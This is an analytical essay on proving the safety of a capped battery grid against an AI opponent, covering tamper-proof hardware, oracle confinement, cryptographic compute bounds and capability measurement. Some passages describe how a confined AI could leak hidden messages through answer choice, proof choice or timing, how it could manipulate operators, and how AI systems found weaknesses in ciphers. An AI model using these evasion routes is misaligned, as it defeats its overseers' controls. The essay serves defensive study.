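A software cap is only as reliable as the computer that runs it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose *provably compliant hardware*, physical devices that provably meet a formal specification. Before a drone flies or a DNA synthesizer starts, secure hardware would check that the action complies with precisely stated rules. They compare such limits to laws of physics because software could break neither. Such a device could enforce a battery's 10 MW cap.

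Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a research program, and they list formal models of tamper detection among its open problems. They would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack. They also want sensors whose readings come with proofs, since someone could alter the signal from a single camera.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more concrete design for AI chips. Each chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that manages the guarantees. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that evidence of tampering is enough to verify claims about how someone has used the chips, but guaranteeing how someone will use them requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets around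 the controls. A battery cap requires this stronger protection because evidence of tampering would not prevent a blackout.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an opponent could deliberately trigger such a response to disable equipment. If the caps on the grid work this way, the modeler has to add "switch off any battery" to the opponent's list of actions.

A memory fault called Rowhammer shows that a correct proof can fail because of the hardware beneath it. Omohundro explains that chip designers use a stack of models, with digital circuits at the top, physical layout below, and electrodynamics below that. Proofs about software use the digital model, in which a bit of memory keeps its value until a program changes it. In real memory chips, repeatedly accessing some cells can flip bits in nearby cells the program never touched. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys.

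Omohundro suggests modeling the physics formally, working out which patterns of access cause flips, and rewriting programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. More recent measurements suggest this would be difficult. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compares physical models with real chips. For one common form of Rowhammer, the best existing model produced only flips from 1 to 0, while the chips showed flips in both directions. The researchers closed the gap with more detailed simulations. They also studied RowPress, a related fault in which keeping a row of cells open for a long time causes flips. RowPress needs far fewer accesses, so a formal model that only counted accesses would miss it.

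In *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) tested 212 memory chips and found that the number of accesses a row can withstand changes unpredictably over time. Measuring every row once therefore doesn't guarantee that the lowest value is a safe limit. They predict that the worst memory module they modeled would have an uncorrectable error every 14,200 hours with simple error correction. If the system also checks its memory about every 65 hours and adds a large margin for rows that have already failed, the figure rises to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. A data center with 10,000 such modules would still have an error about every 77 days.

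At this level, a fitted model has replaced the proof. Fitting is easier to justify for memory chips than for AI systems, because a chip does not change its behavior in response to the model. But an opponent might change the chip. Omohundro accepts ordinary probabilities only for quantities that an adversary can't affect. An engineer's figures for the strength of steel beams, for example, no longer apply if someone has tampered with the beams' manufacture.

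Simple physical limits avoid much of this trouble. Moon and Varshney compare containment to a reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control is lost. A fuse that melts when a battery exceeds its cap has no memory to corrupt and no software to attack, though the modeler still has to allow for the time the fuse takes to melt.

### One bit of influence

An oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. One of the paper's designs limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions a stricter version that can answer only yes or no.

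Ammann extends this idea to long and complicated answers. Suppose an operator asks an AI system for tomorrow's battery schedule, and 1,000 schedules meet the requirements. The system could pass a hidden message to another AI by choosing among them. It can also decline to answer, so it has 1,001 options, which can carry about 10 bits of information. Ammann would require proofs that the schedule is correct and that no other schedule is. The system could then only give that schedule or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the information in the system's choice.

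The argument is sound if the answer is the only thing that gets out. One correct statement can have many proofs, so the choice of proof can also carry a message, and the checker should discard the proofs after checking them. A system that can choose among 1,024 moments to reply can send another 10 bits through timing, unless the operator releases every answer at a fixed time. A system that answers a thousand questions at one bit each can send a thousand bits in total.

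AI systems limited to one bit of output each can still do a lot of damage. Suppose that each of the ten uncapped batteries has its own AI system, which can only deliver the unique correct schedule or decline. The schedules require every battery to supply 12 MW in the evening. If all ten systems decline, the grid loses 120 MW, which is more than the reserve can cover. The operator can prevent this with a safe backup schedule for each battery. Each system then has two options, and the verifier can check all 1,024 combinations. Without the one-bit limit, the verifier would have to check every combination of schedules that the ten systems could propose.

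This approach suits AI systems whose owners are willing to confine them and ask them narrow questions. It does not restrict an opponent's system, which can act without waiting for a question.

### Leaks, persuasion and false reports

Moon and Varshney's model leaves out side channels, unintended paths for information such as the time a computation takes. Whether this matters depends on the guarantee. The 10 MW caps work even if the batteries' systems share everything they know, because the total stays at 100 MW, but the coin-toss strategy in the north–south game works only while the toss stays secret. Limits on what agents can do are therefore safer to rely on than limits on what they know. Cryptographic locks on an interface limit what an opponent can do, but only while it lacks the key and the computing power to do without it.

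People can be part of the interface too. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that this makes small, powerful groups targets. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* mentions a role-playing exercise in which the person playing the confined AI succeeded surprisingly often.

Nobody has a sound model of which messages would persuade which people. A modeler can instead assume that anyone who communicates with another agent might do anything their authority allows. If one employee can raise all the caps to 20 MW from a control room, the bound returns to 1. If only an engineer on site can raise a cap, and each engineer is responsible for one battery, then with 8 MW caps a single persuaded engineer adds at most 12 MW. That brings the total to 92 MW, which the reserve still covers. This arrangement slows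 the response when the operator has a good reason to raise the caps.

Containment verification also can't check whether a message is true. Its boundary rules can refer to an action's type, its arguments and the state of the system, but honesty depends on what the words mean. If a battery's software reports a charge of 80% when the battery is empty, the interface accepts the report because its format is right and its value is plausible. Similarly, Agenra can ensure that an email address comes from a designated directory, but if someone has compromised the directory, the email can still go to the wrong person. A cautious modeler lets each report take any value in its permitted range, or installs a meter that the battery's owner can't reach.

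### Attacks on the world model

False reports are especially dangerous if they enter the world model, because every later proof then starts from the wrong state. A learned world model can also be wrong even when its inputs are true. In machine learning, "world model" often means a neural network that predicts the results of actions, and some researchers propose using one to check an agent's commands before a computer runs them. Whoever influences the commands would then also choose what the network has to predict.

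Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (*False Prophets*, 2026) tested two such networks, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. They generated 700 short programs designed to be hard to predict, ran each in a sandbox, and compared the results with the networks' predictions. The table shows the share of programs whose output each network predicted exactly.

| What makes the program hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
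|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions hidden in the program | 96% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 48% | 31% |
| Chance or unpredictable timing | 31% | 9% |
| Details of software versions | 41% | 9% |
| Dependence on outside devices or networks | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| All programs | 48% | 23% |

The networks did better at predicting whether a program would report success or an error, getting 91% and 77% right. But they were biased toward predicting success. Of the 13 programs that ended in an error, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right error code for 31% and the Code World Model for 8%. A safety check should instead be biased toward predicting errors. The programs were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a network.

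Imgrund and colleagues expect better training to fix some of these faults, such as errors caused by misleading names. Others are fundamental, because no general method can predict how long every program will run, and no network can determine the state of a distant server it has not contacted. The researchers advise developers to treat both the agent and its world model as untrusted.

Some of the fundamental faults arise because the networks predict only one outcome. In one test, three processes each wrote a letter, in an order that depended on the computer's scheduling. Qwen-AgentWorld wrongly predicted that they would finish in the order the program listed them. A nondeterministic world model would include all six possible orders, and the verifier would approve the program only if all six were safe. Tether avoids the prediction by running the command in a disposable copy and observing what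 happens. That works for files, but a power grid can't be copied this way, so its operator has to rely on a model that allows for every outcome.

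## Limiting how much another AI can compute

A cap on a battery protects the grid only while an opponent can't raise the cap. Suppose each of the ten 10 MW caps accepts a new limit only if the command carries a valid code, which the operator computes from the command and a secret 128-bit key. An opponent who learns the keys can raise every cap to 20 MW, and the bound on the probability of a blackout returns to 1.

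In the worst-case recursion, this lock gives no protection. The opponent may send any string of bits, so the maximum over its actions includes sending the right code. Hiding the key from the opponent in the model doesn't solve the problem, because only the amount of computation needed to find the key protects the grid. With unlimited computing power, an opponent who has recorded a few genuine commands could try all $2^{128}$ keys on the recordings and keep the one that reproduces every code.

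Cryptographers limit how much an adversary can compute but let it use any strategy within that limit, including ones nobody has thought of. In a world model, the same approach replaces the set $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma_t$, which contains every policy that a program can carry out in at most $t$ operations. This requires no assumptions about the agent's goals, past conduct or test scores.

*Asymptotic security* is one of two standard ways to state what such an adversary can't do. It applies to a scheme with an adjustable size $n$, usually the length of the key. The scheme is secure if every adversary whose running time grows no faster than some power of $n$ has a negligible chance of success, meaning that for every constant $c$ the chance falls below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. Theorists like this definition because it doesn't depend on the details of the computer. But a scheme can satisfy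 it and still be easy to break at every key length in use, since "large enough" may mean a million bits.

In *concrete security*, a scheme of a fixed size is $(t,\varepsilon)$-secure if every adversary that performs at most $t$ operations succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A world model needs concrete security because it describes a particular lock with a particular key.

### Adding the budget to the world model

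Suppose the verifier has proved that the grid fails with probability at most $\delta$ as long as nobody forges a command. If an opponent with $t$ operations can forge one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$F(\pi,\sigma)\le\delta+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma_t.$$

The first term covers failures that involve no forgery, and the second covers the rest. If the ten caps have separate keys and each is $(t,\varepsilon)$-secure, the second term is at most $10\varepsilon$.

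To justify $\varepsilon$, cryptographers use a reduction. They turn any opponent that forges commands on the grid too often into a program that breaks the code itself. The program has to simulate the grid for the opponent, which also takes operations. If the opponent uses $2^{80}$ operations, the code has to withstand barely more than $2^{80}$ when the simulation takes $2^{50}$, but $2^{100}$ when the simulation takes $2^{100}$. It therefore helps to have a world model that a computer can run in few operations.

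A computing limit lowers the bound only where an opponent has to solve a hard problem to do harm. Swinging ten uncapped batteries at once takes almost no computation, so their bound stays at 1. Finding the worst plan for a real grid might take a very long computation, but $\Sigma_t$ contains every program within the budget, including one that already has the plan written into it. A program can't have the key written into it, because the operator draws the key at random after the program is fixed.

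### A 128-bit key

If the best attack is to guess keys one at a time, $2^{80}$ guesses find a 128-bit key with probability $2^{80}/2^{128}=2^{-48}$, or about $4\times10^{-15}$. With ten caps, the added term is at most $4\times10^{-14}$, which is too small to matter to a grid operator.

Better attacks shorten the *effective key length* $k$, where $2^k$ is the number of operations the best attack needs. If the chance of success grows in proportion to the number of operations $t$, it is at most $\min(1,\,t/2^k)$.

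| Effective key length | $2^{60}$ operations | $2^{80}$ operations | $2^{100}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | $3\times10^{-21}$ | $4\times10^{-15}$ | $4\times10^{-9}$ |
| 112 bits | $2\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0002 |
| 96 bits | $10^{-11}$ | 0.00002 | 1 |
| 80 bits | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 64 bits | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |

An attack that halves the effective length of a 128-bit key leaves 64 bits. An opponent with $2^{80}$ operations then has 65,536 times as many as it needs, so the guarantee offers no protection. A 256-bit key would still have 128 effective bits after the same attack, so the operator can build in a margin in advance, much as it did with the 8 MW caps. Grover's algorithm, which has been public for decades, is one such attack. On a large quantum computer, it would search $2^{128}$ keys in about $2^{64}$ steps, although it gains less than ordinary search does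 from running on many machines at once.

### How AI has tested the conjectures

In a concrete bound, the budget $t$ is much easier to verify than the probability $\varepsilon$. The budget depends on chips, electricity and time, which inspectors can measure. The probability depends on a claim about every program that fits within the budget, including those not yet written. Nobody has proved such a claim for the ciphers and signature schemes in everyday use. People believe it because skilled cryptanalysts have looked for better attacks and failed to find them. This is evidence about what human cryptanalysts can do, so, like any fitted model, it may not hold for a more capable agent.

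In July 2026, an AI system roughly halved the effective key length of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST, the US standards body, was then considering. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack by Claude Mythos Preview. It reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. By the formula above, an opponent able to perform $2^{50}$ operations would have had a success probability of about 0.00006 before the discovery and 1 afterwards.

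Mythos found a weakness in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had survived two years of expert review. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising Mythos was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the scheme's mathematics if it could find one efficiently, and Mythos found one. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and attacking its larger keys remains impractical. But users would have to double the key size to restore the original security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

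Mythos also attacked ciphers weakened by running fewer rounds of their repeated scrambling step. For AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, it sped up the best attack on seven of the ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, equivalent to 8 to 10 bits. The attack still needs the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about $10^{21}$ years at a thousand messages a second. The improvement was larger for LEA, a lighter cipher. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took $2^{86}$ operations, and the new one takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The remaining 11 rounds are LEA's safety margin, and no known attack has yet broken the full cipher.

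People may need longer to check an attack than an AI system needs to find it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES speedup can't be checked this way. Mythos found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. While researchers check such an attack, an operator has to decide whether to keep relying on a certificate whose assumption may already be false.

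In October 2026, two well-known hardness conjectures were disproved, but the concrete bounds changed only slightly. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network with $n$ points. Their textbook algorithms take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and researchers had conjectured that neither exponent could be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm without human input, after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions based on a related problem. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

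For 3SUM, the speedup is a factor of $n^{2}/n^{1.9992}=n^{0.0008}$, ignoring constants. With $n=2^{40}$ numbers, that is

$$2^{40\times0.0008}=2^{0.032}\approx1.022,$$

a saving of about 2%. The work falls from $2^{80}$ operations to about $2^{79.97}$. To halve the work, $n$ would have to be $2^{1250}$, far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also call the hidden constants "enormous", so at $n=2^{40}$ the new algorithm would actually be slower than the old one. A bound of the form "nobody can solve 3SUM for $2^{40}$ numbers in $2^{79}$ operations" may still be true.

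The opposite happened with HAWK. The new attack still takes exponential time, so the asymptotic security changed little, but the concrete bound for the small key no longer holds. A verifier therefore has to recompute $\varepsilon$ for the actual key and can't judge a certificate by whether a famous conjecture has been disproved.

The refutation still weakens the case for concrete bounds on these problems. The exponents will probably improve, and decades without progress are no longer strong evidence that a problem is hard. The conjectures can also fail together. Researchers originally linked dozens of problems by reductions to show that they were all hard, and the same reductions now turn a faster algorithm for one problem into faster algorithms for others. Two locks based on linked problems could therefore both fail at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list several problems that their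 method does not speed up, including the version of 3SUM with four or more numbers, so an operator who wants two independent locks should at least choose problems with no known link.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to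 assume that the weaknesses affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography.

The announcement doesn't include an estimate of how much computation an attack would take, and the companies are not publishing their methods. An outsider therefore can't work out a new $\varepsilon$ for a lock that uses RSA, and a cautious verifier would set it to 1 until the operator replaces the lock. The weaknesses were always there, so any certificate that relied on the affected mathematics had a false bound from the day the verifier issued it. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, an opponent may also find them, or may already have done so secretly.

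Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any single one. For a safety certificate, this means naming each hardness assumption and withdrawing the certificate if one fails. Changing the algorithm stops forged commands once the caps reject the old codes, but an opponent can still decrypt messages it recorded earlier.

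These events can be read hopefully. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that AI has become good at cryptanalysis at a convenient time, when the world is already choosing new algorithms, and that the problems that survive will deserve more confidence. This seems right if some do survive, which Green doesn't take for granted. A problem that the best current AI systems have failed to break has passed a harder test than human review, though later systems haven't been tried on it.

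### Public advice from a stronger system

A compute budget for the opponent has to include whatever other systems compute for it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) studies an attacker and a defender who have limited computing power but can both get advice from an AI system without such limits. They play one game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. The defender wants a *maximin* strategy, which has the best worst case. The attacker wants a *minimax* strategy, which keeps the defender's expected payoff as low as possible even if the defender replies perfectly.

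The theorem covers generic games, roughly those without coincidental ties between payoffs. It assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations and similar problems. Under these assumptions, three conditions can't all hold.

1. *Maximal helpfulness:* in every such game, the advice enables the defender to compute a maximin strategy.
2. *Non-maximal harmfulness:* in at least one game, the advice doesn't enable the attacker to compute a minimax strategy.
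3. *No situational awareness:* the AI gives the same advice to both players, along with everything they need to interpret it.

The proof is short. If the advice is public and lets the defender compute a maximin strategy, the attacker can compute that strategy too. The attacker can then derive its own minimax strategy by solving a system of linear equations.

For example, in a variant of the north–south game, the controller guards one half of the grid while an opponent attacks one half. The table gives invented probabilities that the grid survives.

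| | Attack north | Attack south |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard north** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Guard south** | 0 | 1 |

The advice is to guard the north with probability 2/3, which gives a survival probability of 2/3 against either attack. The attacker sees that the controller's best strategy uses both options, so the minimax strategy must make the controller indifferent between them. If the attacker strikes the north with probability $q$, that requires

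$$q+0.5(1-q)=1-q,$$

so $q=1/3$. In a game this small, the attacker needs no help. With thousands of options on each side, the hard part is finding out which options the best strategies use, and the defender's strategy reveals exactly that.

How much the advice adds depends on an unproved conjecture. Mattsson and colleagues show that finding a minimax strategy from scratch is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that parallel processors can greatly speed up solving linear equations, but not some of these problems. If that belief is wrong, the attacker could find its strategy quickly without advice. A second version of the theorem uses a game in which the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the resources can be split exactly equally, which is a famously hard question,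 and the defender's best strategy reveals the answer.

The advice doesn't weaken a true worst-case guarantee. The controller that guards the north with probability 2/3 still survives with probability 2/3 against every attacker. The theorem matters to a modeler who hoped to do better by assuming the attacker can't work out a good strategy. Suppose the modeler expects the attacker to choose sides by tossing a coin, and so has the controller always guard the north. The expected survival probability is 0.75, but it falls to 2/3 if the attacker plays the minimax strategy, and to 0.5 if the attacker also learns what the controller is doing.

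This is a practical concern because an opponent with a modest budget of its own could have paid a public AI service for work like the HAWK attack, at roughly $100,000. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI are restricting access to their findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. In the theorem's terms, restricting the findings gives up the third condition, and the safeguards give up some of the first, since defenders will also get less help testing their own locks. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users or encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it, but warn that an attacker may imitate a defender for as long as the advice is worth the effort.

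Sometimes publishing only part of what one knows is enough. In one of their examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. Each side expects a payoff of 1/2 whether the AI reveals nothing or everything. If the AI reveals the state only when the defender's choice matters, the defender's expected payoff rises to 3/4. The warnings in December worked similarly, telling people which algorithms to replace without explaining how to break them. The comparison isn't perfect, because attackers also learned where to look.

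An AI can also reveal information by staying silent. In another example, an AI publicly confirms every strong defender. Attackers conclude that the remaining defenders are weak and attack them heavily, and the average payoff to defenders drops from 2 to −3.5. A public list of grid operators who have already replaced their locks could similarly draw attacks to those who haven't.

### Physical limits and monitoring

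The hardware side of the bound is easier to support. By Landauer's principle, a computer at room temperature needs at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules to erase one bit. If testing a key erased only a single bit, $2^{80}$ tests would need about 3,500 joules, which a kettle uses in two seconds. The minimum for $2^{128}$ tests is about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly Britain's electricity use for a year. The minimum for $2^{256}$ tests is the Sun's total output over about $3\times10^{22}$ years. Physics alone therefore protects 256-bit keys very well from guessing, but it doesn't rule out $2^{80}$ operations. These minimums don't apply to reversible computers, which in principle avoid erasing bits.

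Real hardware uses far more energy. Assume, for illustration, that each test takes a billionth of a joule. A facility that draws one gigawatt then tests $10^{18}$ keys a second and completes $2^{80}$ tests in two weeks, so $2^{80}$ is too small a budget for a powerful opponent. The same facility would need 40,000 years to complete $2^{100}$ tests, which would use about twice the energy that the world uses in a year. A modeler could defend a budget of $2^{100}$ tests, and the bound on the chance of finding a 128-bit key would still be $4\times10^{-9}$.

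Energy use on this scale is hard to hide, especially from a grid operator. Inspectors could also count advanced chips, or require chips with tamper-proof enclosures that report how their owners use them. An opponent can evade these measures by renting machines in many places, breaking into other people's, or building specialized chips that test keys more efficiently. Mattsson and colleagues leave open whether limiting an attacker's access to computing would help defenders.

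The count of an opponent's computing power doesn't have to be accurate. An inspector who misses 99.9% of it underestimates it by a factor of 1,000, which reduces security by about 10 bits. With a 128-bit key and a counted budget of $2^{100}$, the true bound on the opponent's chance of finding the key would be about $4\times10^{-6}$ instead of $4\times10^{-9}$. The discovery about HAWK-256 removed 26 bits, and halving the effective length of a 128-bit key removes 64. Better monitoring can't make up for losses of that size. If the effective length fell to 64 bits, the one-gigawatt facility would find the key in 18 seconds, so even changing keys every day would not help.

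In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a research proposal from the think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest basing safeguards against a superintelligent attacker on fundamental limits from computational complexity, information theory and physics. They present this as a hypothesis and don't expect perfect protection. In their example, two people exchange messages while an AI tries to read them. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the two take keys offline, shield their equipment, adopt post-quantum algorithms and finally use a one-time pad.

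*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report, objects that an attacker can get around cryptography by manipulating people, and that the Stuxnet malware already crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The objection is correct, but the cryptographic bound still holds because it covers only attacks on the code. The modeler has to list the other routes as separate actions. Software errors also belong on that list, since Claude found exploitable mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries before it attacked any of the underlying mathematics.

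A one-time pad removes the need for a limit on computation. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of computation can reveal the right one.

The operator can protect the caps in a similar way. It stores a list of random 40-bit codes in each cap, keeps a copy offline, and uses each code once. An opponent can't compute an unused code from earlier ones, so it has to try its guesses on the lock itself. If the lock shuts after three wrong attempts, the opponent succeeds with probability $3/2^{40}$, or about $3\times10^{-12}$, whatever hardware or algorithms it has. Someone has to deliver the codes by hand, which is practical for ten batteries but not for the internet. The opponent can also shut the lock by entering three wrong codes. The operator then can't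 change that battery's cap until an engineer visits, but the cap stays at 10 MW.

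## Using measured capability as a limit

Caps and one-time codes help only if the grid's operator has installed them. Without caps, each of the ten batteries can swing 20 MW against a reserve of 100 MW, and an opponent that breaks into the batteries' software can make them swing together. The number of batteries it can break into depends partly on its skill, which developers and governments try to measure when they test AI systems.

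Suppose the opponent takes over $m$ batteries and makes them all swing, while each of the others swings independently with the fitted probability of 0.1. The grid fails if at least six swing in total, so for $m$ up to 6 the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{k=6-m}^{10-m}\binom{10-m}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-m-k}.$$

| Batteries taken over | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0.0009 |
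| 2 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1 |

An operator who can tolerate a failure probability of 1% therefore needs $m$ to be at most 2. This limit is a *capability bound*, an assumed upper limit on what another agent can achieve. The bound of 2 still relies on a fitted model for the batteries the opponent doesn't control. If those swing with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, even one takeover raises the probability of failure to 2%, above the operator's 1% limit.

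### From a test score to a transition

To get $m$ from a test, let $\theta$ be the opponent's score, and let $K(\theta,t)$ be the set of tasks that an agent with this score can complete within time $t$. The modeler gives the opponent an action, such as "make battery 3 swing", only if $K(\theta,t)$ contains the task of getting control of battery 3. The worst-case recursion then runs over only these actions. Unlike a fitted model, the recursion does not predict which of its abilities the opponent will use.

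The best-known score of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the AI system runs. It tests the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each task length.

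Suppose that a human expert would need 40 hours to take over one battery, and that doubling a task's length halves the agent's odds of success. Then an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ hours takes over a battery with probability $h/(h+40)$.

In March, Cotra (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November, according to a report cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems could finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. The table gives the probability of failure after one attempt on each battery.

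| 50% horizon | Chance of taking over one battery | Failure if attempts are independent | Failure if one flaw opens all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 12 hours | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 40 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 66 hours | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

If attempts are independent, the grid meets the 1% target at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval but fails about three times in four at the top. An operator couldn't tell from this measurement alone which case applied to their grid.

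The last column is probably more accurate for batteries of one design. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate near 50% can therefore mean that the agent reliably solves half the tasks, and in that case an agent that can break into one battery can break into every battery like it.

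### How far off the horizon could be

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. A March analysis from METR (2026) suggested that one correction to the statistical model might lower the time horizons of leading systems by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% was possible. METR also warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

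*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times more closely. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The growth rate is much more robust, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

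The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that the new set includes much longer tasks, which should help with the 16-hour limit.

Some critics think the horizons are far too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading systems met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

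If Naam's factor of 33 applied to breaking into batteries, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to about 1.2 hours, and the probability of failure after independent attempts would fall from 0.50 to 0.0005. A verifier shouldn't rely on the lower figure. Much of the gap is probably because office work is messy and hard to score. An attacker can easily see whether a battery has swung, and METR's tasks have similarly clear goals that can be checked automatically. But an attacker on a live grid has to work in an unfamiliar network without being noticed, which few benchmarks require, so the true figure may lie in between.

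### What cyber tests measure

Cybersecurity tests are closer to the actions in the grid model. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of them into one index and compared Claude Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Most of these tests measure *exploit development*, in which the agent already knows of a flaw and has to use it. To take over a battery, an opponent usually has to find a flaw as well. Leading systems had nearly maxed out every test Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations, several of which were using Mythos Preview to check their software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in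 May. But Anthropic's program also provided up to $100 million in credits, so earlier systems might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

These results could support very different values of $m$ for the same opponent. $m$ might be 0 if the battery makers audit their code as thoroughly as curl's maintainers do, or 10 if they have never paid for an audit.

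The conditions of a test matter as much as the score. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks, ExploitGym, switches off standard security protections, while another, ExploitBench, leaves them on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole chain of attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on these simulations. A grid operator would want to ask about well-defended systems, but according to Quinn, the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack them.

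A single rating can also rank agents wrongly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A modeler who took $\theta$ from the general index and assumed that a higher score means a larger $K(\theta,t)$ would underestimate what Fable 5.1 can do to a battery's software.

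### Tests give lower bounds

An agent that completes a task in testing can do it at least sometimes, but it may also be able to do tasks it didn't complete. Its test score is therefore a lower bound on its capability, whereas a safety proof needs an upper bound.

On Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Every other system failed all ten of its attempts. With 95% confidence, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%. An agent that failed all ten could therefore still have a success rate of about 26%, which would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more independent attempts.

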